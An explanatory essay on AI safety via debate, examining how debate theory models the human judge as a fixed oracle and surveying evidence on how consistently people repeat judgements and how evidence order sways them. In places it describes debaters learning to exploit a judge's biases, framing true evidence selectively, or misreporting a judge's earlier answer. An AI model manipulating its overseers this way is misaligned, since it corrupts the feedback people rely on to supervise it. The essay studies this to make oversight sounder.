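# How consistent are human judges, and does AI debate need them to be?

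## What does debate theory assume about the human judge?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposing sides of a question. A human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* and based it on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debaters learn to win by being honest, and the judge gets reliable answers to questions far too hard to answer alone. Researchers classify debate as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that outperform their supervisors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point to a related method already used in large-scale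 training for mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One debater has written a large set of changes to a program. The other reviews the code and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first debater traces the function through that input, step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, claiming that the library does not behave as the trace shows. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. The debate can stop here because a person can look up which version is running, so the judge doesn't have to understand the rest of the code.

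That debate ends on a question judges can answer consistently, because everyone who looks up a version number finds the same one, whenever they look. Other debates end on questions that are harder to answer consistently. In a review of the research on caffeine and learning, the last open question may be whether a particular study contains a clear methodological flaw. Competent people disagree about such things, and one person may well answer differently a week later. The proofs showing that honest debaters win treat both kinds of question alike.

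### The judge as an oracle

Irving and colleagues intend debate for "fuzzy humans", but in their mathematics they replace the human judge with any fast algorithm that takes a statement and returns true or false. They showed that with such a judge and debaters of unlimited computing power, debate can settle every question in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

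For example, Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number x, and how many there are up to x/2, which together give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about n rounds.

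*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the human as an oracle. This lets the theory include questions of judgement, as well as questions like whether a number is prime, where the answer does not depend on who asks or when. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers a program's questions, called queries, in one step, without showing how it reached the answer. The paper uses two kinds of oracle.

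The deterministic oracle is a function O from strings of l bits to {0, 1}, where each string encodes a question and the output is its one answer, yes or no. The stochastic oracle answers a query z with an independent random draw, and z alone determines the probability of "yes". Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, specify that this independence extends to "repeated instances of the same query". If a judge says yes to z three times in four, the chance of a yes is still three in four each time z is asked again, whatever the earlier answers were. Both oracles are fixed, meaning that the answer, or the probability of each answer, depends only on the question.

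The stochastic version is more realistic, but the two 2026 protocols from Brown-Cohen's and Li's groups both return to the deterministic one. Li and colleagues write that all earlier debate theory treats human judgement as a black box, and that further progress requires giving this up, because they prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs without using information about the structure of human judgement. Their proposed change would therefore assume additional regularities in the judge. It would not address the concern that real people may lack the regularities the theory already assumes.

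### Where the proof uses the assumption

The deterministic protocol of 2023 is short enough to follow in full. Let M be a long procedure, T steps in all, some of which put a query to the oracle. M might be a plan for the caffeine review, with an instruction to exclude every study that has a clear flaw. The transcript of M is the record of what it writes at each step, and the last entry is its verdict. Debater A claims that the verdict on some input x is yes, and debater B disputes this. (The theory papers call the debaters provers.) A fixed procedure, the verifier, runs the final check and can put questions to the judge. The debate then goes like this:

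1. A writes out the whole transcript.
2. B names one step that A has supposedly got wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks that one step. If the step is a query, the verifier asks the judge. A wins if the entry is right and loses if it is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require two guarantees from a debate protocol. Completeness means that when the claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness means that when the claim is false, A wins with probability at most s against an honest B, whatever A does. They require c to be above one half and s to be below it. With a deterministic oracle, their protocol reaches c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins.

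The proof is short. If the claim is true, A runs M, copies out the true transcript, and passes the check wherever B points. If the claim is false, A's transcript has to end in the wrong verdict, so at least one entry does not follow from those before it. B also runs M, compares the two transcripts, and points to that entry. Each debater does little more work than running M. The verifier makes a constant number of queries however long M is, and the judge would have to give only one answer even if the procedure contained a million human judgements.

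The proof assumes that A, B and the verifier consult the same oracle O, but in practice they do not. When a debater "queries the oracle" during training, it predicts what a human would say from what it has learned about human judgement. A person answers only the verifier's queries. This saves human time, but it also means that the proof holds only if the debaters can predict the answer that the judge will actually give.

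Suppose an honest A has written "yes, clear flaw" at step 412 because the judge would say that on most days. B has no better move, so it challenges step 412. The judge happens to say no, the check fails, and A loses despite making a true claim. If the judge departs from the predicted answer with probability p at the disputed step, an honest A wins with probability 1 − p, rather than with certainty as in the theorem. A dishonest A can also win by chance, if the judge happens to endorse a false entry that B has correctly challenged. Because B chooses which step to dispute, p is the judge's inconsistency on the least predictable query in the transcript, which may be far above the average.

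The result also depends on a less visible assumption, that the judge would answer an isolated step exactly as they would after reading the 411 steps before it. The result is attractive because it lets a constant amount of human judgement verify whatever very extensive human reflection could. Only under this assumption can a person who reads one step replace a person who reads everything. A function of the question satisfies it by definition, but a person may not.

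In the stochastic protocol, A only has to predict the probability of a human's answer, not the answer itself. A might state a probability of 3/4 that a human would find the flaw. If B objects, the verifier collects repeated answers and checks whether the share of yeses matches A's figure, within a tolerance set by the proof. The probability must stay the same across those repeated answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that accurate simulation of human judgement on any query may be too much to expect of the debaters. They leave as open problems what happens when the debaters have only an approximate oracle and when the judge's oracle is wrong on some of the queries.

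### Five properties to test

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), asks that assumptions about humans be sensible in advance, open to experimental test and convenient in proofs. The assumption that the judge is a fixed oracle is convenient in proofs but too coarse to test directly. It combines five properties, which can fail separately and so need to be tested separately.

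| Property | A test | Deterministic oracle | Stochastic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repetition | One person, same item, two occasions far enough apart to forget the first answer | Needs it | Needs only the same probability |
| No dependence on earlier material | Same item after different cases or arguments, or with the options in another position | Needs it | Needs it |
| No dependence on wording | Same content in different words | Needs it in practice | Needs it in practice |
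| No drift over time | Same items early and late in a session, or months apart | Needs it | Needs it |
| Independence of repeated answers | Many answers to one item; does one predict the next? | Does not arise | Needs it |

The entry for wording reads "in practice" because the formal definition of the oracle doesn't require it to ignore wording. The oracle is a function that takes a string as input. "Does this study have a clear flaw?" and "Is this study free of clear flaws?" are different strings, so it may return yes to both. The proof would still hold, but only for the outcome under one particular wording, which is not what a debate is meant to establish. The problem is worse in protocols where a debater breaks a claim into sub-claims, because the debater then words the questions. Holland and colleagues make a related point about evidence, that a debater who says only true things still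 chooses how to frame them and in what order to present them.

The independence assumption is hard to test. It takes many answers to the same question, and people remember what they said. Two answers per item are not enough, since some questions are easier than others and this alone makes answers correlate across items. It also matters who answers. Two pools of raters could both answer yes to a query 3/4 of the time. In the first, every rater says yes three times in four. In the second, three quarters of the raters always say yes and the rest always say no. If the verifier draws a new rater at random for each answer, it cannot tell the pools apart, and both behave exactly like the stochastic oracle. If it keeps asking one rater from the second pool, it gets the same answer every time, so repeating the question adds no information. A pool can therefore satisfy the independence assumption even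 if each member, asked alone, would violate it. In the caffeine example, the disputed question does go to several raters, so the stochastic theory may be better read as a theory of panels than of a single judge.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

None of the five properties requires the judge to be right. Completeness and soundness don't require it either, because the theory defines a true claim as one that M accepts when O answers its queries. A judge who always overlooks a certain statistical fallacy, regardless of the wording or time of day, is a perfect deterministic oracle. The honest debater predicts the mistake, writes it into the transcript and wins, so the debate reaches the wrong conclusion with probability one.

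A judge's inconsistency sets a minimum for their error rate. When a person answers the same yes-or-no question both ways while the facts stay the same, one of the answers is wrong. Someone who changes their answer on 20 per cent of the questions between two rounds therefore has an average error rate of at least 10 per cent across those rounds. Perfect consistency doesn't limit error, because a judge who never changes an answer can still be wrong on every question.

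In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument that a developer would have to make to show that a debate-trained system is safe. They lean towards treating consistency as the lesser worry, because they expect judges' random errors to average out over training, leaving systematic error as the concern. The AISI post on systematic errors similarly says that a procedure can overcome noise by sampling more, but must find different questions to ask to overcome a systematic error. Both claims hold for noise that is drawn afresh each time. They do not obviously cover a judge who leans towards yes after a vivid argument and towards no after a dull one. Such a judge's errors look random across all possible contexts, but they are a bias within any one context, which the debaters supply.

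### Sorting the errors

People who label data for machine learning pose the same problem in a plainer setting, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to sort their errors. They borrow it from psychometrics and survey research, where an observed answer is a true value plus error. For annotator i, item j and occasion t they write

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t).

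μ is the item's true label, and the other three terms are error. β is the item's difficulty. For example, even careful readers will stumble over "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", because it's unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. ρ is a stable tendency of the person. An annotator without medical knowledge, for instance, misjudges a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures each time they see it. σ is situational noise, such as when a distracted annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" false despite knowing it's true. The sum is a leaning towards the correct label, which a further function turns into a probability.

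Item difficulty belongs to the question, so on its own it makes the judge wrong without breaking any of the five properties. But on a hard item the judge only slightly favours one answer, so a small disturbance that would change nothing on an easy item flips the answer. Judges may therefore be least consistent in debates that focus on the most contestable step. Personal tendency is harmless as long as the same judge answers and the debaters have learned that judge's habits. It does harm when they have learned the average rater's habits and a particular rater judges instead, and it breaks independence when the verifier keeps returning to one person. Situational noise breaks sameness on repetition. The stochastic oracle allows such noise if it is drawn independently for each answer, but Chew and colleagues' examples include fatigue and hunger, which last for hours and so affect neighbouring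 answers together.

Chew and colleagues looked for these sources of error in real data, a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and two months later the same four reviewed everyone's labels and explanations blind. With the consensus label as the truth, the chance of error varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between trials (0.22). When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. How much of the disagreement is attributed to difficulty and how much to the individual annotators therefore depends on whether one assumes a single right answer. For tasks where a single answer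 should not be assumed, Chew and colleagues extend the model to give each annotator an individual truth, μ(j) + δ(i, j). In a debate with such judges, each judge is a different oracle, and the debaters must know which one they are facing.

The evidence is limited to four annotators and one task, and the trial figure is the weakest of the three. It seems to measure how whole rounds differed from each other, which is closer to drift than to one person's inconsistency on one item. The model also has no term for what the annotator had just seen or how the question was asked. Chew and colleagues list order effects, fatigue and learning as future extensions. Until the model includes them, their influence ends up in the other terms, largely in σ, where history dependence is counted as noise.

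### What experiments on people would have to settle

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, were the first to set out in detail what debate researchers need to learn about people. They thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge, who is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, reaches better conclusions through debate than alone. Debate makes a weak judge's bias worse, because the debaters learn to appeal to it. This suggests that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. They called the threshold an intuition and did not know whether people are above or below it.

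Because language models of the time could not debate, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed experiments with people as both debaters and the judge. Each experiment would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. The paper listed seven underlying questions: how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be told from bad ones (ideally without knowing the right answers), whether skill in one field carries over to another, whether training helps, which kinds of question people answer well, which forms of debate are easier to judge, and whether several judges together do better than one. It also reported a small trial in which two experts debated a point in complexity theory, and a layperson who sat through the debate took the liar for the honest one for a mundane reason. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never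 noticed.

Whether the same judge would give the same verdict again is not among the seven. It comes up only indirectly, where they suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who had more time, or rephrasing probability questions to reduce bias. The omission is a little surprising because, as they stress themselves, debate is for questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can score a judge's accuracy on them. How often a judge repeats a verdict can still be measured on those questions, because it requires no answer key.

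UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which starts from Irving and Askell, has since moved closer to this. It puts systematic human error first and calls for experiments with human participants on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols in practice, one of the questions on which its authors know of no earlier work.

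## Does the same person give the same answer to the same question twice?

Researchers usually measure this with a test-retest design. They give people a set of items, wait, present some of the items again and count how often the answers match. This measures intra-rater consistency, or how well people agree with themselves. Studies far more often report how well different people agree with each other. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their own labels.

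The main flaw of the design is that people may remember an item and simply repeat their first answer, which doesn't show that they would reach the same judgement afresh. A longer gap makes this less likely, but it also gives people time to really change their judgement, by learning something or becoming stricter. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that varied the gap, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew. Either fading memory or a real change of standards would explain that decline. Many of the 56 papers do little to separate the two explanations, because 15 don't give enough information to work out the gap and most of the others repeated the items within a single session.

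*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a check that doesn't require asking a judge the same question twice. A judge who prefers argument A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so a cycle reveals an inconsistency within one session. The check only works for comparisons, and it is weak when the judge has to pick a winner every time. Six of the eight possible patterns of choice among three arguments contain no cycle, so a judge who chooses at random passes three-quarters of the time. The check also tests less than a fixed oracle requires, because a judge who ranks arguments by one standard on Monday and by the opposite standard on Tuesday passes on both days.

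### Agreement, kappa and correlation

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that get the same answer both times. It can make a judge look more consistent than they are when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge reads 100 studies for the caffeine review twice, months apart, and marks ten as clearly flawed each time.

| | Second reading: flawed | Second reading: not flawed |
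|---|---|---|
| First reading: flawed | 3 | 7 |
| First reading: not flawed | 7 | 83 |

The two readings agree on 86 of the 100 studies. But a judge who picked ten studies at random each time would be expected to agree with themselves on 82, because both readings would leave most studies unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both figures are correct. The judge is fairly predictable across the whole pile, but of the ten studies they first called flawed, they changed their mind about seven. If a debate turns on one of those ten studies, the 86 per cent is misleading.

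When people give scores on a scale, researchers often measure their consistency with a correlation. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, asked people how likely it was, from 0 to 100 per cent, that an unclear video frame came from an event such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the annotators rated 60 of their frames again. Their two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. A rank correlation compares only the order of the items, so someone who raised every score by 20 points would still get a perfect 1, even if this changed verdicts that depended on passing 50 per cent.

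None of these measures directly shows how often a debater can predict the judge's answer, which is what the debater needs to know. For yes-or-no questions, though, percentage agreement sets limits on it. If a judge gives their usual answer to each question 80 per cent of the time, independently each time, two answers to the same question match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A debater who knows the judge's usual answers can predict correctly 80 per cent of the time. A second judge, who always gives the same answer to 36 per cent of questions and is equally likely to give either answer to the rest, also repeats 68 per cent of their answers (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but nobody can predict this judge correctly more than 68 per cent of the time. In general, if the answers are independent and the repeat rate is r, the best possible prediction rate lies between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2.

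The two judges look identical in a test-retest study that reports only the overall rate. But in a debate, the opponent chooses which step to dispute. An honest debater wins at least 80 per cent of challenges in front of the first judge, while chance may decide every challenge in front of the second. So it matters a great deal whether people's changes of mind are spread evenly or concentrated on particular items.

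### Experts who see the same evidence again

The most careful evidence comes from forensic science. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier test. Each examiner was given 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared, without being told that they were repeats. One print in each pair was of the kind people leave by accident, and the other came from a known person. The examiner could decide that both came from the same finger (an identification), that they didn't (an exclusion), or that the evidence was inconclusive.

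Examiners repeated about 90 per cent of their decisions on prints from the same finger and 86 per cent on prints from different fingers. When they changed their minds, they usually moved to or from "inconclusive". They repeated 236 of 265 correct identifications, changed 9 to exclusions, and withdrew the other 20 without switching to exclusion. They repeated 426 of 470 correct exclusions, and none of the other 44 became an identification. Debate judges usually have no "inconclusive" option. If these examiners had been forced to choose, some of their changes to or from "inconclusive" might have been reversals.

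Of the 389 same-finger pairs, there were 257 on which all the examiners had agreed the first time about whether to make an identification, and decisions changed on only 2 of them. Decisions changed on 44 of the other 132. The examiners' own difficulty ratings also helped predict which decisions they would repeat. They repeated 92 per cent of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69 per cent of those they had rated as difficult or very difficult. For exclusions the figures were 88 and 70 per cent. In this respect the examiners resemble the judge who is certain about some questions and guesses at random on others.

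Memory doesn't seem to explain much of their consistency. During the first test, some examiners happened to see the same accidental print twice, typically a week apart, and had to decide each time whether it was good enough to identify someone. They gave the same answer 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.7 per cent after seven months. Either they had forgotten the prints within a week, or remembering them hardly helped them answer consistently.

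The 90 per cent figure leaves out pairs that an examiner had wrongly excluded the first time, which Ulery and colleagues analysed separately. Examiners repeated 68 of these 226 errors, or 30 per cent. That is low for people who repeat most of their correct decisions, so many of these errors were lapses that a second look would catch. But 30 per cent is more than three times these examiners' average rate of wrongful exclusion, 8.8 per cent, so an examiner who had made the error once was much more likely than usual to make it again. Part of this comes from the prints, since a different examiner would have made the same error an estimated 19 per cent of the time, and the rest presumably comes from the examiner.

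Wine judges do much worse. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year over four years. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines at a time, three of which came from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten scored the identical wines within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

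These tastings put the three glasses into one flight, so forgetting over months can't explain the differences in a judge's scores. The wines tasted just before each glass could, but this design can't separate their influence from randomness. In a follow-up, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested that judges should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 with themselves to count as experts. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. Fewer than 30 per cent of the judges in either of two studies reached that threshold.

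### People who label text and compare AI answers

A debate judge's work is closer to data annotation, where people read a short text and choose from a fixed set of answers. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited American crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed both rounds, and on average they gave the same label 74.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 80.5 per cent for deciding whether an expression refers to something, 74.4 per cent for whether a text is offensive, 72.6 per cent for whether one sentence follows from another, and 69.2 per cent for whether a text is positive, negative or objective. The average kappa was only 0.23, so this fairly high agreement was not far above chance.

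Some of the inconsistency may come from inattention, which is common in paid online work. The items were also unusually hard, because the researchers had picked ones that earlier annotators disagreed about. This selection makes the result a worse estimate of average consistency but more relevant to debate, where contested items matter most.

The study also helps answer a question left over from the stochastic oracle, which is whether raters split because individuals waver or because they hold fixed but different opinions. People with fixed opinions would always agree with themselves, however much they disagreed with each other, while people who all wavered in the same way would agree with themselves no more often than with anyone else. The annotators agreed with each other on 66.7 per cent of items and with themselves on 74.2 per cent, which is much closer to the second case. Fingerprint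 examiners show a similar pattern. On prints from different fingers, they disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70 per cent as often as with a colleague's. For these tasks, asking the same person again after a long gap is a bit like asking someone new, but five answers from one person in one afternoon might not be independent.

People can change their answers even on matters of taste, where they are only reporting their own reaction and there is no outside fact to get wrong. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers and marked each as annoying or legitimate. The software showed each of them 80 items a second time, disguised as new ones. One researcher kept the same label for 61 of the 80 and the other for 67, so they changed their answer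 on an average of one item in five.

The two researchers gave the same label 73.6 per cent of the time, but the kappa was 0.18. Most uses annoyed neither of them, which raised the raw agreement. Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of them, only 19 annoyed both. Each researcher was much more consistent with themselves about what was annoying than with the other. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came mostly from lasting differences in taste.

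The study closest to a debate judge's task concerns preferences between AI responses, which developers widely use to train language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, and said which they would rather receive and how strongly. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68 per cent). They stuck with their choice more often when they had first called an answer "much better" (34 of 46 cases, or 73.9 per cent) than when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6 per cent).

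Participants could also call the two answers about the same, so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance, though it agrees with what the fingerprint examiners' difficulty ratings showed. The 68 per cent may overstate participants' consistency, since after only three days they may have remembered their answers to their own questions. The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences to test their model of what people want. That makes sense for training data, but a debate judge can't skip a question because it seems close.

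A grammatical task is at the other extreme. In *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) analysed household inventories written in Marseille between 1258 and 1446, marking each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the others. The same phrases recur throughout these documents, so he sometimes analysed identical wording weeks or months apart. Across 286 such pairs of decisions, he agreed with himself on 99.3 per cent of the parts of speech and 99.65 per cent of the grammatical relations. Pizzorno calls these figures an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to analyse consistently. He was also correcting a computer's analysis, and in the later rounds he changed only 14 to 18 per cent of the words, so some of the agreement may come from leaving the software's correct analysis unchanged both times.

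### What separates the stable tasks from the unstable ones?

The annotation data don't support the idea that people are more consistent about facts than about opinions. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators were about as consistent in judging offensiveness as in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually regard as the more objective task. Two specialists then tried to sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They rarely agreed, and the categories they settled on didn't predict which items annotators would answer the same way twice.

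Expertise doesn't explain the difference either. Hodgson's wine judges were experts, and so was the reader in Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. This reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. They placed the boundaries fairly consistently (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73) but chose the labels much less consistently (0.17 to 0.29), although they had invented the labelling scheme.

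This is only one reader, but the same person made both kinds of decision about the same texts, with the same gaps in between, so the difference in stability must come from the question rather than the reader or the passage of time. In two of the three myths, the reader tended to go through much the same functions each time but start them one step earlier or later. The reader seems to have understood the story consistently but been less consistent about where one category ends and the next begins.

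Ulery and colleagues explain the fingerprint results in a similar way. The quality of a print varies continuously, but the examiner has to choose one of a few decisions without a numerical rule for where to draw the line. A small change in what the examiner notices alters the decision only when the print is close to that line. Their data on judging the quality of single prints fit this explanation well. Examiners repeated 93 per cent of their decisions that a print was good enough for an identification and 85 per cent of their decisions that it was useless. The category in between, for prints good enough only to rule someone out, has a borderline on each side, and examiners repeated 55 per cent of those decisions.

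The best explanation of the evidence is that answers are stable when the item is far from any borderline. A clear rule can help by settling where the borderline is. Pizzorno had detailed written guidelines, while the reader of the myths had only seven words. But Pizzorno's texts were also short and formulaic, and no study here changed the rules while keeping the material the same, so it's hard to say how much the guidelines contributed. The guidelines didn't remove every doubt. One of the only two phrases he analysed inconsistently contained the word *lapidis*, "of stone", which he treated once as a noun and once as an adjective, even though his guidelines have a rule for this kind of word.

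Whether a flaw in a caffeine study is "clear" can be a borderline question, unlike what a library's version number is. For debates that depend on whether a flaw is clear, the hard cases are the relevant comparison. People repeated their answers about 70 per cent of the time for difficult fingerprints and 59 per cent of the time for slight preferences between AI answers.

### Do people know what they preferred?

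Choice-blindness experiments test whether people notice when someone else changes their answer. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. They noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of cases, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made.

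Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with the task that developers use to collect preference data. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one, then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, or 200 times in total, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

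One participant chose a response that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the response they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet. The participant praised that response as specific and accurate, and repeated a detail that appeared only in it.

Wu takes such results as evidence that people construct preferences while answering rather than recall stable ones. The experiment gives this view some support, because people who firmly remembered which answer they preferred and why ought to object more often when shown the wrong one. But part of the effect could have more ordinary explanations. The page had no label or side-by-side comparison, so participants had to remember the wording of a text they had just read and had little reason to care about. They may also have trusted the website more than their own memory, or noticed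 something odd and carried on. Forty per cent of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine described the swaps in the questionnaire afterwards although they had reported none during the experiment.

Some participants who hadn't reported a swap still gave reasons that matched their original response, not the one on the screen. They had evidently kept some trace of their first judgement, even if it wasn't strong enough to make them object.

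A debate judge doesn't need a stored preference to be consistent. The fingerprint examiners probably didn't remember most of the prints after seven months, but they still repeated about nine in ten decisions because they examined the evidence again and reached the same conclusion. Wu never asked participants to choose again between the original two responses, so the 91 per cent figure doesn't measure how often they would have changed their minds, and it doesn't contradict the 68 per cent repeat rate for preferences between AI answers.

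The experiment does undermine the use of a judge's explanation as a check on the verdict. Participants' reasons for the swapped choices were no shorter than their reasons for real ones and took no less time to write. A researcher who saw only the reasons for a swapped choice could easily take them as evidence of a considered preference.

Reminding judges of their earlier decisions also carries a risk. Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. If a debater misreports a judge's earlier answer and the judge doesn't notice, the false report may affect the judge's next answer.

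## Does the answer depend on what the judge saw before?

People always reach a question after seeing something else, which can change their answer even when the question and the evidence stay the same. A fixed oracle, by contrast, treats a query the same way whether it comes first or four-hundredth.

Psychologists use "order effect" for four different findings: a person's judgment can change with the order of the evidence, the order of the questions, the case they judged before, or the position of the answer options. These effects have different causes. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) point out that the position of an option affects someone as they pick an answer, while the order of evidence affects them earlier, as they put the information together.

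### The order of the evidence

In principle, the order in which a judge sees evidence shouldn't matter. Under Bayes's rule, each item multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the item is if the claim is true than if it is false. An item that doubles the odds and an item that halves them cancel out, whichever comes first.

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed that people do something simpler. They start from their current belief and adjust it, and the size of the adjustment depends partly on how much room the belief has to move. In this belief-adjustment model, a person who states a belief after every item follows two rules:

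Evidence for the claim: new belief = S + β(1 − S)p

Evidence against the claim: new belief = S − αSn

S is the current belief, from 0 to 1. The strengths of the supporting and opposing items are p and n, also from 0 to 1, and β and α are the person's sensitivity to evidence for and against. Supporting evidence raises the belief by a fraction of the distance left to 1, and opposing evidence lowers it by a fraction of its current value. The higher the belief, the more opposing evidence lowers it and the less supporting evidence raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

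Suppose the judge in the caffeine debate starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a study has a clear flaw. One debater shows that many participants dropped out, and the other shows that the result holds when the dropouts are counted. Each item of evidence has a strength of 0.4, and α and β are both 1.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
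| Flaw, then defence | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Defence, then flaw | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The judge ends up siding with whoever spoke last. The two rules imply that the gap between the final beliefs is always αβpn, here 0.16, whatever the starting belief. The model therefore predicts a recency effect, in which later evidence counts for more, and this effect is larger when the conflicting items are stronger. It predicts no order effect when both items point the same way.

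*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments in which people gave more weight to later evidence when the evidence conflicted (a recency effect). The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, and it remained after training meant to help people understand the task.

We can roughly check the rule against a medical experiment described in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012). In it, 315 physicians estimated the chance that a woman had an infection, and their initial estimates averaged 0.67. Among those who read her history and physical examination first, the average rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they saw the laboratory results. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after they read the history and physical examination.

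The laboratory results reduced the average belief by 35 per cent in one order and 34 per cent in the other, which fits the proportional cut the model describes. The history and examination fit less well, closing 33 per cent of the distance to certainty when they came first but only 27 per cent when they came last. If they had closed 33 per cent when they came last, as the model predicts, the final estimate would have been 0.63 instead of the observed 0.59. A later experiment that presented the same task differently found no order effect.

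### Evidence in mock trials

In mock trials, volunteers read a criminal case and judge the defendant's guilt. These studies have found recency effects but also primacy effects, in which the side heard first has the advantage. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, suspected that the result depends on when the experimenter asks for a judgement. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, loosely based on the case of Sally Clark, whom an English jury wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons.

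About half the participants gave a probability of guilt after every piece of evidence. Their final figure averaged 67 per cent when the prosecution came last and 48 per cent when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted too. The others judged only after reading each side's full set, and order made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as one block. The corresponding averages were 61 and 55 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

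These results contradict another prediction by Hogarth and Einhorn, who expected recency in complex tasks regardless of how people gave their judgements. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a whole set of evidence before judging fit it into a story, so its order matters less than whether the events are coherent.

The people who judged piece by piece also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Given those estimates, their beliefs moved roughly as Bayes's rule requires, so they weren't simply careless. If each piece had seemed equally strong in both orders, the final figures should have roughly matched. Either the order changed how strong the evidence seemed, or small departures from the rule added up over eight steps.

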